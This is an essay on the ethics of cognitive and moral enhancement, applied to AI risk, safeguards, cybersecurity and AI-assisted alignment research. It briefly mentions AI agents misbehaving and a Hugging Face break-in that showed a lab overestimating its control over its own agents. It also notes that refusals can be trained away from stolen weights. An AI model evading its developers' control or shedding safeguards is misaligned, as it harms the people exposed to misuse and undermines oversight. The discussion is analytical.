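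This result fits well with Bostrom's model. If more spending on safety made an initial risk of 50% fall by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best delay would drop from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%. Old people would get their treatment sooner and young people would face less danger. So even someone who is impatient for superintelligence and cares only about people now alive has a strong reason to want much more work on safety.

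### Which parts of the medical reasoning survive

The first premise, that we should weigh what people would lose against what they would gain, carries over to AI. It requires opponents of superintelligence to count the deaths superintelligence might prevent, and developers to show that it would prevent them and that safer medical research could not do so soon enough. The second premise is true of only some people. A person with a few months to live is in the same position as the heart patient, but most people have decades left and can wait for a safer system.

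Premise 3 is false because the people who would bear the risk are not the ones who decide, and some of them would gain little. Medicine lets a dying patient risk her own life but not other people's, so that permission does not carry over to AI. The stricter standard for enhancement does carry over to AI whose main benefit is greater wealth. For AI that could save lives, the most useful medical comparison is a patient with a slow disease, whose doctor would advise improving the operation first but not putting it off forever.

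## Is it easier to do harm than good with greater intelligence?

Bostrom's surgery comparison concerns a system whose makers hope it will do good, but greater intelligence can also be dangerous because some people will use it to do harm on purpose. *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, argues that this makes it risky to raise people's intelligence without also improving their morals. Savulescu usually defends enhancement, and has argued that we have a duty to provide it where it would greatly improve people's lives, so the warning does not come from a general dislike of biotechnology.

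### An old psychology and new weapons

According to Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, a summary of their book of the same name, human morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people with simple tools. People in such groups felt bad about hurting one another, mistrusted strangers and thought mostly about the near future. This worked well enough when nobody could injure more than a few neighbours. It works badly when a government can start a nuclear war, or when billions of people each add an undetectable amount to climate change. The original argument has five steps:

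1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed it up.
3. In a huge population, a few people will want to cause such harm unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. No method of moral enhancement can achieve this now or in the near future.
5. Therefore scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse still, until effective moral enhancement is available.

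The words "in one respect" matter because critics often read the conclusion as saying that cognitive enhancement should wait. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) deny that it should, because finding a means of moral enhancement may require faster science. They do think that technology has been for the worse on balance ever since it gave people the power to end life on Earth, and will be until people can handle that power responsibly.

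The moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu propose would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They believe both have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in their sense of justice, so drugs or genetic changes might affect these traits. They admit that such treatments could do very little at present, but they think treatment should be compulsory for everyone if it ever becomes safe and effective.

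### How the danger grows with numbers

A small calculation shows why they want moral enhancement to be compulsory. Suppose *n* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The probability of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in a year |
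|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | more than 99.99% |

The danger in the table rises without anyone becoming more wicked. With a million capable people, a treatment that made each of them half as likely to act would lower the yearly risk only from 63% to 39%. A treatment that worked perfectly but reached only 90% of them would leave 100,000 people untreated and a yearly risk of 9.5%. Even if it reached 99%, the risk would be about 1% a year, or 39% over fifty years.

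Real people do not act independently, since they join movements and copy one another's crimes. The formula also leaves out defence. If only a fraction *s* of attempts gets past the defences, *p* becomes *p* × *s*. Suppose cognitive enhancement raises the number of capable people from 100,000 to a million, but also improves the defences so much that only one attempt in twenty succeeds. The yearly risk then falls from 9.5% to about 5%. So a population with more dangerous people can still be safer if the same intelligence helps defenders enough. Persson and Savulescu doubt that it will because of premise 1.

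### Cars, vaccines and houses of cards

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) finds premise 1 totally implausible. Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 and said that it is almost never possible to save that many lives as quickly. Harris replies that in December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight carrying 290 people, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb. His other main example is vaccination. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and its eradication still saves lives every year. Vaccines took a long time to develop, but so did the semiautomatic handgun, which took centuries.

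Persson and Savulescu think such rescues depend on luck. Today, anyone with a car could drive into a crowd, but hardly anyone will get the chance to save as many people, because that requires a threat to many lives and someone in the right place to stop it. They also point out that the campaign against smallpox lasted ten years and had to reach every country, whereas spreading a disease takes less time and much less medical knowledge.

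Persson and Savulescu's more fundamental reason is that life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it. A killer therefore takes away all the good that the victim's future would have contained, whereas a rescuer secures only one of the conditions for that future, and the person she saves may still die of something else next week. Similarly, a nuclear power could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

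Persson and Savulescu seem right that, on an ordinary day, it is easier for one person to do harm than good. But how a society fares also depends on how many people try to do each, and far more people work as nurses or engineers than plan massacres. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu concede something close to this to the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for that reason. They answer that people also do harm by mistake or as a side effect of pursuing something else. If a system works only when many parts work together, an accidental change is more likely to damage it than to improve it.

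So premise 1 is a poor guide to the average effect of greater intelligence, but a better guide to the worst case. Vaccines can easily save more lives than a century of murders takes, but saving those lives cannot make up for an event that kills everyone.

Accidents also limit what moral enhancement could achieve. Harris borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's idea that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that one of them may be enough to cause a disaster. Making people kinder would not necessarily make them more careful, and cognitive enhancement might do more to prevent such mistakes. Persson and Savulescu accept that carelessness is a danger too, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

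### The freedom to do wrong

Harris also objects that moral enhancement threatens freedom. In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and that a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right.

Persson and Savulescu reply that a treatment that makes people do what they think is right more often would not make them less free. If we can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what we do, treated people would be as free as naturally virtuous people. If freedom instead requires that our choices are not fully determined, no treatment could be fully effective, and people would keep whatever freedom they have now.

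This is a good answer to the idea that reliable goodness is incompatible with freedom, but it ignores who does the determining. The dean who hypnotised Beth into being industrious seemed to damage her autonomy, even though an industrious person can be perfectly free. A compulsory drug looks more like the dean's hypnosis than like growing up with kind parents. Persson and Savulescu later imagined a more extreme device, the God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's intention just before they would commit a terrible crime. Harris (2016) asks in *Moral Blindness* whether anything that takes away the choice to be good could properly be called a moral enhancement. The machine might save many lives by preventing crimes, but it would leave people's characters much as they were.

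Harris also objects that a drug to weaken hostile emotions might weaken the ones morality needs, such as anger at a torturer. He prefers education, which he credits with much of the decline in racism, because he thinks prejudice usually rests on false beliefs. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps but doubt that it is enough. People often know what is right and fail to do it, as Harris himself says, and the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s suggest that hostility to outsiders can return quickly when conditions get worse.

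### Can progress supply its own remedy?

Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that if moral enhancement needs better science, slowing science down may delay the remedy as well as the danger. Cleverer scientists might discover how to make people more moral and how to deal with climate change. Fenton thinks these benefits are underrated by Persson and Savulescu, who compared further progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount. The prize would be large for people living with serious disease or failing crops, even if it looks small to someone with a comfortable life.

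Persson and Savulescu can accept most of this, because they want some of the extra research to go towards moral enhancement. But that leaves the question of who should become cleverer first. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose giving cognitive enhancement first to the researchers who work on moral enhancement, under regulation. Once a safe and effective moral enhancement existed, others could have cognitive enhancement only if they also accepted the moral kind. This would keep the number of dangerous people low while moral enhancement is being developed, but it depends on choosing trustworthy researchers before anyone can make them trustworthy. Savulescu and Persson acknowledge a similar difficulty, which they call the bootstrapping problem: the people who develop and select moral enhancements will themselves need them.

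This debate may be wrong to treat cognitive and moral enhancement as separate. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which needs more than a store of facts. They describe Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships collapse and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. He has knowledge but no wisdom. Since wisdom is also a moral good, they conclude that aiming at real cognitive enhancement already involves aiming at some moral improvement. They also argue that nobody can improve compassion or gratitude without improving something cognitive, because these emotions involve judgements, for instance that someone is suffering undeservedly or has done us a favour.

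This may be true of flourishing, but it does little to reduce the danger. A drug that improved only concentration and memory would help a malicious chemist whether or not philosophers called it cognitive enhancement. Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful. They suggest dropping the two labels and asking what else each proposed enhancement would change, whether it would make people treat each other better, and whether it would increase the risk from destructive technology.

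### Malicious users and aligned models

To apply the argument to AI, we replace enhanced people with people who use capable models. Premise 2 then becomes more plausible. An enhanced person would still need years to become a virologist or programmer, but a model can supply much of the skill to anyone who can describe what they want. Premise 3 remains true because a model with millions of users will almost certainly have some malicious ones.

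*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) similarly worries that science will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would speed up their discovery. Nielsen adds that a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm for a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo. So alignment corresponds to moral enhancement only if it includes refusing to help with serious harm. A model that simply did what each user intended would increase the number of capable people in the table without making any of them less dangerous.

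Nielsen's warning also applies to human intelligence amplification. People who became much more intelligent might be better at controlling a rogue AI, but some of them might find new ways to do harm.

AI differs most from human enhancement on premise 4. Nobody knows how to make a population reliably more altruistic, but developers already train a model's dispositions directly. They can reward it for refusing dangerous requests, test it on thousands of invented cases and train it again if it fails. The results are far from perfect, and AI agents have misbehaved even without a malicious user. Still, developers have a working method they can improve, whereas Persson and Savulescu had little more than a research programme.

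Developers can also apply safeguards to every copy. Suppose a million people could use a model to cause a catastrophe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and every attempt would succeed without safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls from 63% to about 1%. A moral drug would have to reach nearly everyone to reduce the risk that much, but a developer can take a single afternoon to update all the copies it runs.

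The advantage disappears once copies are outside the developer's control. Someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can train the refusals away. Copies also share their weaknesses, so if one user publishes a way round a safeguard, every malicious user can try it until the developer fixes the problem. And a safeguard on one company's model doesn't stop people from using a rival's model that lacks it. So developers can't simply choose the 99% level in the example.

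Harris's worry about freedom mostly doesn't apply to AI. A safeguard changes the model, not the user's mind, so it is more like a locked medicine cabinet than a God Machine. A user who wants to do harm is still free to choose otherwise, and gets no moral credit or blame for what the model refuses to do. (If models ever had moral status, training their dispositions would raise the problems about designed servants instead.) But his worry about precision is more serious for AI. A security engineer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it may make exactly the same request, and a model that refuses both hinders the repair as well as the attack.

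Nyholm also connects Persson and Savulescu's account of human psychology with AI through the way people treat machines. People tend to treat machines as if they had human qualities, and they overestimate some of the machines' abilities while underestimating others. He concludes that either developers must take more precautions than they do now or people must get better at dealing with these systems. Ordinary, well-meaning users therefore add to the danger too, because they can cause accidents by trusting a system too much.

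### Attack and defence in computer security

Computer security is a good test of premise 1, because AI is already very capable at it and the same skill serves both attackers and defenders. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview so capable at hacking that it at first gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure important software. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the model did significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

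Sceptics thought the alarm over Mythos was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites some who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of security benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which matters for premise 1. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack is mainly useful to attackers, although defenders can use it to work out which repairs are urgent.

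In October 2026, defenders faced a crisis over PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over machines running PHP in early August. A small group then spent about ten weeks secretly preparing a repair, which required changes to around 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. Before the official release, details of the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. The maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, and website operators around the world rushed to install them (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

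According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did. It is less clear how much damage attackers did afterwards. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), published on 4 November, describes the attack as ravaging servers. A month later, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

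As with a house of cards, doing damage here takes less work than preventing it. An attacker needs only one route into one neglected server, while the defenders had to rewrite thousands of lines of code and then persuade millions of operators to install the result. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Knowing about a flaw is not enough to remove it. Ferreira reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. Such delays become more dangerous when AI can turn a flaw that once seemed too hard to exploit into a working attack.

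But Harris's point about vaccines also applies. Once an operator installs a repair, that flaw is gone for good. If AI helps defenders remove flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, software should gradually become safer, even though each repair takes more work than an attack. The dangerous period is when attackers have the new capability and defenders have not finished using it to repair flaws. This is a strong reason to give it to defenders first, much as Gordon and Ragonese would enhance the researchers first.

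We can't safely assume the same result in other fields. A company can replace faulty software overnight and restore lost data from a backup, but there is no way to make eight billion people immune to a disease that quickly, and deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed. Premise 1 is therefore more worrying for AI that helps with biology than for AI that helps with hacking, even if the two models are equally capable.

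### AI that helps with alignment

A reply like Fenton's can also be made about AI. If more capable models can work out how to make models safe, advancing capabilities may bring that about sooner. METR's tentative finding that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration in capabilities progress at Anthropic makes this more plausible, though the finding does not cover progress in safety.

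A lot depends on whether researchers can measure progress. If they can count how often a model deceives its users, an AI agent can try a change to the training, see whether the count falls and try again. In much of alignment research, though, researchers must first decide which problem matters and what would count as solving it. An agent cannot learn this judgement by trial and error unless somebody can already tell good answers from bad ones.

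Fenton's reply is therefore probably about half right for AI. More capable models should speed up alignment research that reduces known, measurable faults. They will probably be less useful for noticing that everyone is measuring the wrong thing, a mistake that could leave a model with excellent scores and a serious hidden defect. The bootstrapping problem also applies, since a laboratory that relies on AI to make AI safe must either trust systems whose safety is in doubt or have people check the work.

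Even where models help, the benefit depends on what laboratories use them for. An agent that can reduce deception in one model can probably also help make the next one more capable, and if safety and capabilities research both double in speed, safety does not catch up. So Fenton's point is a good reason to direct existing models towards alignment and defence, but a weaker reason to build more capable ones before that work is done.

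## Giftedness, mastery and earned achievement

The American political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind human enhancement, and he thinks this objection would hold even if enhancement were safe and available to everyone. People who build AI may have the same attitude. If a laboratory showed that its next model was safe, that the public had agreed to it and that nobody could misuse it, objections based on risk, consent or malice would no longer apply, but Sandel's still could.

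### The drive to mastery

In *The Case Against Perfection*, an article he expanded into a book three years later, Sandel (2004) objects to the "hyperagency" of enhancement, the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He thinks it makes people forget that their talents are not wholly their own doing, however hard they work at them. He calls this fact the giftedness of life, and thinks that appreciating it is partly a religious attitude but also makes sense outside religion. Before making this argument, he rejects more familiar complaints. To the worry about a designed child's autonomy, he replies, as Habermas's critics do, that nobody chooses their own genes. He also argues that enhancement open to all would not make sport unfair, because some athletes have always had better genes than others.

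Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because he sees it as a high-tech form of striving that leaves no room for natural gifts, not because it saves effort. People admire natural gifts in sport as well as hard work. Baseball fans admired Pete Rose, who excelled through grit, but they also admired Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look easy. Nobody thinks that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract.

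He expects the loss to spread beyond sport. People who had chosen their talents would be less humble about them. They would also be responsible for much more. A coach can now blame a player for standing in the wrong place, but one day he might blame him for being too short. Finally, successful people would feel less obligation to share what they earn, since the best reason for sharing is that their talents came to them by luck. The general argument has four premises:

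1. Our talents are partly a matter of luck, and it is an important good that people recognise this.
2. A drive to master those talents makes people lose sight of it.
3. Enhancement expresses this drive and strengthens it.
4. People who lose sight of their luck become less humble, bear too much responsibility and feel less solidarity with the unlucky.
5. Therefore we have a strong reason not to pursue enhancement, even if it is safe, freely chosen and available to all.

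Sandel makes a separate claim about parents. We choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities but do not choose our children, and he thinks this is why parenthood teaches what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". May distinguishes accepting love, which affirms a child as he is, from transforming love, which tries to help him do better. A parent needs both, and Sandel thinks parents who design a child have too little accepting love. Defenders of enhancement reply that parents already pay for private tutors and tennis camps. Sandel agrees that these practices are similar to enhancement, but takes the similarity as a reason to criticise high-pressure parenting too. Someone could accept all of this and still see nothing wrong with an adult who takes a drug to improve her own memory, so the two claims should be tested separately.

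### Is it wrong to want mastery?

The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel in 2005. *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection* (Kurtulmuş, 2018) explains her point that people can want mastery as a means to something else, as one end among several, or as their only end. Someone who wants it as a means to health still values something outside her own will. Someone who wants it as one end among several can still be glad of good things that come without her efforts. Even when mastery is the only end, the act may be permissible. In Kamm's example, a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness purely because he wants power over nature isn't admirable, but nobody should stop him.

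Sandel answered in his 2007 book that he was worried about enhancement as a habit of mind and was not accusing each user of a bad motive. He also worried about changing ourselves to fit the world when we should be changing the world to fit us. This makes his position more plausible but weaker, because a habit can be regrettable without making any particular act wrong. *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a sympathetic review on Crooked Timber, notes that Sandel does not explicitly call for a ban. Kurtulmuş thinks the point about fitting the world is really about identity, because a person willing to change anything about herself whenever circumstances rewarded it would have no settled character for the changes to benefit.

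Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, asks whether the argument makes sense without God. An event can be unbidden for one person and chosen by another, as when a speaker cancels at the last minute and surprises the organisers. If God exists, every event is like this, because some agent is responsible for it, so humility towards events is humility towards God's will. If God does not exist, leaving things to chance means leaving them to a process with no purpose, and it is hard to see why we should be grateful to it. Kahane adds that mastery differs from wilfulness. Parents who choose genes for the sake of a child's welfare follow a standard they did not invent. Parents who only wanted to impose an arbitrary will might as well pick traits at random, as the genetic lottery already does.

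Kahane seems right about gratitude, but premise 4 doesn't depend on it. A rich person can see that she might easily have lacked her talents without thanking anyone for them, and that is enough to support sharing. So the part of Sandel's argument about solidarity requires only that talents are a matter of luck, while the part about the proper attitude to nature probably does need something like a religious premise.

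Allen Buchanan attacks premise 3 in his book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), he gives the example of a man who is having his eyesight corrected and asks for slightly better than normal vision because he likes watching birds. The man wants to see more birds, not to control his whole life. Buchanan also argues that cleverer people who lived for 400 years would still be vulnerable to natural disasters and to one another, so much would remain beyond their control. He accepts that a threat to character should be weighed when deciding which enhancements to pursue, but he denies that it is decisive and finds no objection strong enough to outweigh the reasons in favour.

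Even Leon Kass, who shares Sandel's distrust of enhancement, finds the idea of giftedness incomplete. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (The New Atlantis, 2003), he observes that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease. We cannot tell from gratitude which gifts to keep and which to fight. Kass thinks we need to know what is good about human nature in particular, such as the way a life rises and declines. This makes the argument more specific, but it also gives opponents more to dispute, since many people see nothing good about declining.

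### Developers are not like parents

Sandel's claim about parents has no clear counterpart in AI. Laboratories train several versions of a model, keep the one that performs best and retire it when a better one is ready. A parent who treated children this way would be monstrous, but nobody owes unconditional love to a piece of software. (If a model had moral status, its developers might owe it something, but that would be closer to the duties of an employer or a guardian.)

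Openness to the unbidden would even be a fault in a developer. Engineers choose the data, the rewards and the amount of computing power, but they don't choose each of a model's abilities and have to find out what it can do. In that respect a new model is more like a child than a bridge. But a laboratory would be negligent if it discovered an unexpected talent for deception and accepted the model as it was. Transforming love without accepting love is bad for children, but it is roughly what safety requires with a potentially dangerous machine.

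The claim about mastery fits AI better. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will end ageing, disease and scarcity wants to bring far more under human control than the birdwatcher does. Buchanan argued that if Sandel objects only to enhancement without limit, his objection is a platitude, because no serious defender of enhancement wants that. Limits on AI, however, are in dispute. OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on superintelligence, but the laboratories have not agreed what those limits should be.

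Buchanan also considered whether enhancement might make people falsely believe that they were in control, and asked for evidence that so many would be deluded. There is some evidence of this in AI, at least among developers. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had overestimated its control over its own agents, though one failure does not establish a general habit of overconfidence.

Kamm's example of the scientist also applies to an AI researcher who cares only about power over nature. If his system safely cures blindness, his motive doesn't make his work impermissible. But the example assumes that the cure is safe. When safety depends on the researcher's judgement, his motive gives others a reason to check his work. Similarly, if a surgeon who loved difficult operations more than healthy patients recommended a risky operation, the patient would want a second opinion.

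### More power, less control

Kass's point about mastery applies to AI almost unchanged. He argues that someone who controls the means of changing nature without knowing which goals are good has not achieved mastery, because his goals will then come from some impulse or whim. He paraphrases C. S. Lewis's claim that man's supposed conquest of nature turns out to be nature's conquest of man. A highly capable AI system that would pursue any goal its owner typed in would be an extreme case of having the means without knowing which goals are good. A misaligned system would be worse, since its owner would not control the means either.

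So a project that began as a drive to mastery could leave people with less control than they have now. Kahane's distinction shows why this would not answer Sandel, even though people who lived alongside superintelligence would meet the unbidden every day. What such a system did would be unbidden for most people only in the way that the speaker's cancellation was unbidden for the organisers, because someone built the system and might have built it differently or not at all. Kahane remarks that we feel the unbidden most sharply when others violently impose their will on us, and nobody should take that as a lesson in humility.

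He also turns Sandel's charge against people who would ban a technology to preserve the unbidden, arguing that they are trying to control the future themselves, perhaps out of fear of an unfamiliar one. The same is true of people who want to pause AI, and of alignment researchers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all control is arrogant. It does not answer someone who opposes superintelligence because it might kill people, since wanting to control a danger to others is not a vice.

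Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risk of an AI takeover, takes up the same problem in his essay *On Green* (2024). In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, green is the colour of nature and of harmony with it. Carlsmith uses the word for an attitude of respect and restraint towards what one did not make, and thinks that the people most worried about AI tend to undervalue it. They can explain part of it as caution, since an old forest may contain something that nobody yet understands. But Carlsmith suspects that respect for the forest could be fitting even for someone who understood it completely. He is also wary of green because nature contains a great deal of cruelty and disease, which is much the same reason that Kass finds giftedness incomplete.

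Before anyone builds a superintelligence, this attitude and ordinary caution both favor holding back. Afterwards they may conflict, because this attitude might favor letting a new kind of mind develop in its own way, while caution would favor keeping it under firm control. Carlsmith's essay is part of a series on how far people should try to control AI and the future, and he doesn't think appreciating green settles that question. A forest also differs from an AI system in important ways, since people can leave a forest and it has no plans that involve them.

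Buchanan's wider approach to enhancement is less convincing for AI. He thinks that biotechnology will change human beings anyway, so the useful question is how to manage it. In *Beyond Humanity?*, a review of Buchanan's book, Jotterand (2011) answers that one society's decision to enhance its members would affect the whole species, and that whether to do it should remain an open question. He mentions the Fukushima nuclear accident, after which Germany and Switzerland began to give up nuclear power. His answer is stronger for AI, because a frontier model can affect other countries within days. The development of frontier models also depends on a few laboratories that have shown they can delay their work, which makes the outcome harder to call inevitable.

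### Solidarity when success depends on machines

Sandel uses insurance to explain solidarity. Healthy people share the cost of illness because they don't know who will fall ill, and if they could find out from genetic tests, those with good prospects would leave the pool. Suppose 1,000 people insure themselves against a disease that ten of them will get, at a cost of $100,000 per case. Each person pays $1,000. If a test could identify 900 people who were certain to stay healthy, they would have no reason to pay, and the other 100 would have to pay $10,000 each.

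This part of the argument largely carries over to AI, because it requires only good predictions. An AI model that forecast illness from medical records and shopping habits would break up the insurance pool just as a genetic test would, even if nobody's genes had changed. Governments can prevent this by making insurance compulsory or by forbidding insurers to use the forecasts. Sandel mentions that the US Senate had voted to prohibit genetic discrimination in health insurance.

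His larger fear was that people who chose their own talents would think they had made themselves. People who rely on AI have less reason to think so. A consultant might use a frontier model to finish in an hour what used to take her a week. Her income would then depend on a system that other people built and trained on the writing of millions of strangers. If luck is a reason to share, she would have more reason to share than when she relied on her own talent. That is what she ought to believe, but she may not believe it. Many people who inherit money believe they deserve it, and she may credit her success to her skill with the machine.

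Sandel's "explosion of responsibility" is more likely to carry over. He reports that on some baseball teams, players who took the field without stimulants were criticized for "playing naked". A doctor who misses a rare disease may face similar criticism if a model would have caught it. An unemployed man may hear that he should have learned to use AI, even if other obstacles also keep him out of work. But when an AI agent makes a harmful mistake, the user, the company and the developer can each blame somebody else. Sandel thought the real danger of enhancement was the growth of responsibility and that its erosion was a distraction, but AI may well bring both.

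None of this shows that more capable AI would be bad for the poor overall. A free AI tutor might help a child in a bad school more than her rich neighbours' solidarity did, and a society could reasonably accept some loss of solidarity in exchange.

### Intelligence as a gift from God

Religious writers can supply the premise that Kahane finds missing. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, describes intelligence as a gift from God and part of what it means to be made in his image. But the Church also regards science and technology as collaboration with God in perfecting creation, and in Genesis God calls human beings to till the earth as well as keep it. On this view, people can honour the gift by building more capable machines, so long as they use them well.

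The Vatican's main concern is that "intelligence" now refers to two different things. Engineers call a system intelligent if it gives suitable answers, however it arrives at them. For the Vatican, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, learns from and with other people, and wants to know the truth for its own sake. Its note follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing reason, which works through an argument step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. A friend who knows the right thing to say and a craftsman who sees a form in a block of wood both show intelligence in this fuller sense. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

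This is a claim about what capabilities are more than an argument against advancing them. If it is correct, a superintelligence could outperform everyone at every task and still lack what makes human intelligence valuable. It could be just as dangerous without it, since breaking into a power grid, for example, does not require a love of truth. The note also describes AI as confined to a logical-mathematical framework that limits it. That is less persuasive, because a physicist might also describe a brain mathematically, and few people would infer that its owner cannot think.

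Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the Vatican adds that nobody should ascribe undue worth to AI and quotes a biblical warning against worshipping things people have made. This is almost the reverse of Sandel's fear that people would end up with nothing to admire outside their own will. An idolater admires something that human will produced and forgets where it came from.

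Pope Leo XIV discussed enhancement and AI together in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented in May 2026. The National Catholic Register (*Magnifica Humanitas*) calls the encyclical's passage on transhumanism and posthumanism a key one. According to The Catholic Herald (2026), one of the dangers the encyclical covers is the quest to escape limits and achieve self-mastery, which alienates people from God and from each other. The Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life, a Vatican department, says that human frailty can foster care and openness to others. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* connects this idea with bioengineering and quotes the Pope's warning that people may end up "having more without being more".

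The objection to escaping limits applies mainly to enhancing people. It also applies to AI when someone hopes to use it to become more than human, but it hardly applies to a model that forecasts storms. The Pope's demand to "disarm" AI has a different basis. He wants to free AI from a mentality of armed competition, prevent monopolies, and deny that technical power confers a right to govern. Readers can agree with all of this without thinking of intelligence as a gift.

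### Help that a person cannot follow

Kass also objects to how enhancement works. Someone who learns courage by facing what frightens her can see how her effort leads to the result. If a drug removed her fear instead, she would feel the effect without understanding it in human terms, and Kass says the drug might as well be magic. He thinks people can't fully own changes made this way.

An AI tutor does better on this test than a pill does. It works through words, and a student who follows its explanation of why a proof is valid understands both the explanation and her own progress. She needs to follow the lesson, not the process that produced it, which nobody can explain exactly for either an AI model or a human teacher's brain. Kass is also more lenient toward technologies outside the body, since we can in principle see them working on us and walk away.

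Other uses fail the test. A person who accepts a model's advice without understanding the reasons for it, or whose mood an app adjusts by choosing what she sees, is in much the same position as someone who has taken the drug. As models become more capable, more of their advice may rest on reasoning that no user could follow, even with an explanation. A doctor might then have to choose between a treatment she understands and one that works better. Most patients would want the second, which suggests that intelligibility matters more for changes to a person's character than for the choice of an antibiotic.

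Authenticity raises a similar issue. Kass imagines a drug that perfectly mimics falling in love, and says that it would matter to him if a woman declared her love only because she had taken it. A widow might feel the same about a beautiful letter of condolence if she learned that a chatbot had written it and the sender had barely read it. A better chatbot would write a better letter without solving the problem, because she wanted the words to come from her friend.

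### Achievement without an achiever

Critics of enhancement often call its successes hollow. Sandel writes that as the role of a drug grows, our admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist. He doesn't think this is the main problem, but Kass gives it more weight: "'Personal achievements' impersonally achieved are not truly the achievements of persons." Kass says that using a calculator doesn't give him knowledge of arithmetic, and he doubts that a chip that loaded a physics textbook into his brain would give him knowledge of physics.

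A defender of enhancement can reply that the enhanced person still acts. A student who takes a stimulant has to read the book herself, and a surgeon whose drug steadies her hand still performs the operation. Kass accepts cases like these. The dispute is therefore about how much of the work the person does, and the reply gets weaker as that share shrinks. With AI, the person's share of the work in mathematics has now fallen to zero or close to it.

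On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. To see what the problem is, take a transformation *T* that turns each vector in a space into another vector, respects addition and scaling, and never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. A subspace *M* is invariant if *T* never moves anything out of it:

*T*(*v*) is in *M* whenever *v* is in *M*

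The whole space and the zero vector alone always satisfy this, so mathematicians look for an invariant subspace in between. A complex space with a finite number of dimensions, two or more, always has one, because the transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. With infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. For example, the transformation that turns the sequence (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) into (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) maps no line through the origin into itself, but the sequences that begin with zero do form an invariant subspace. The question was whether every such transformation on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary geometry, has an in-between invariant subspace that is also closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences.

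Claude's paper proves with a counterexample that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

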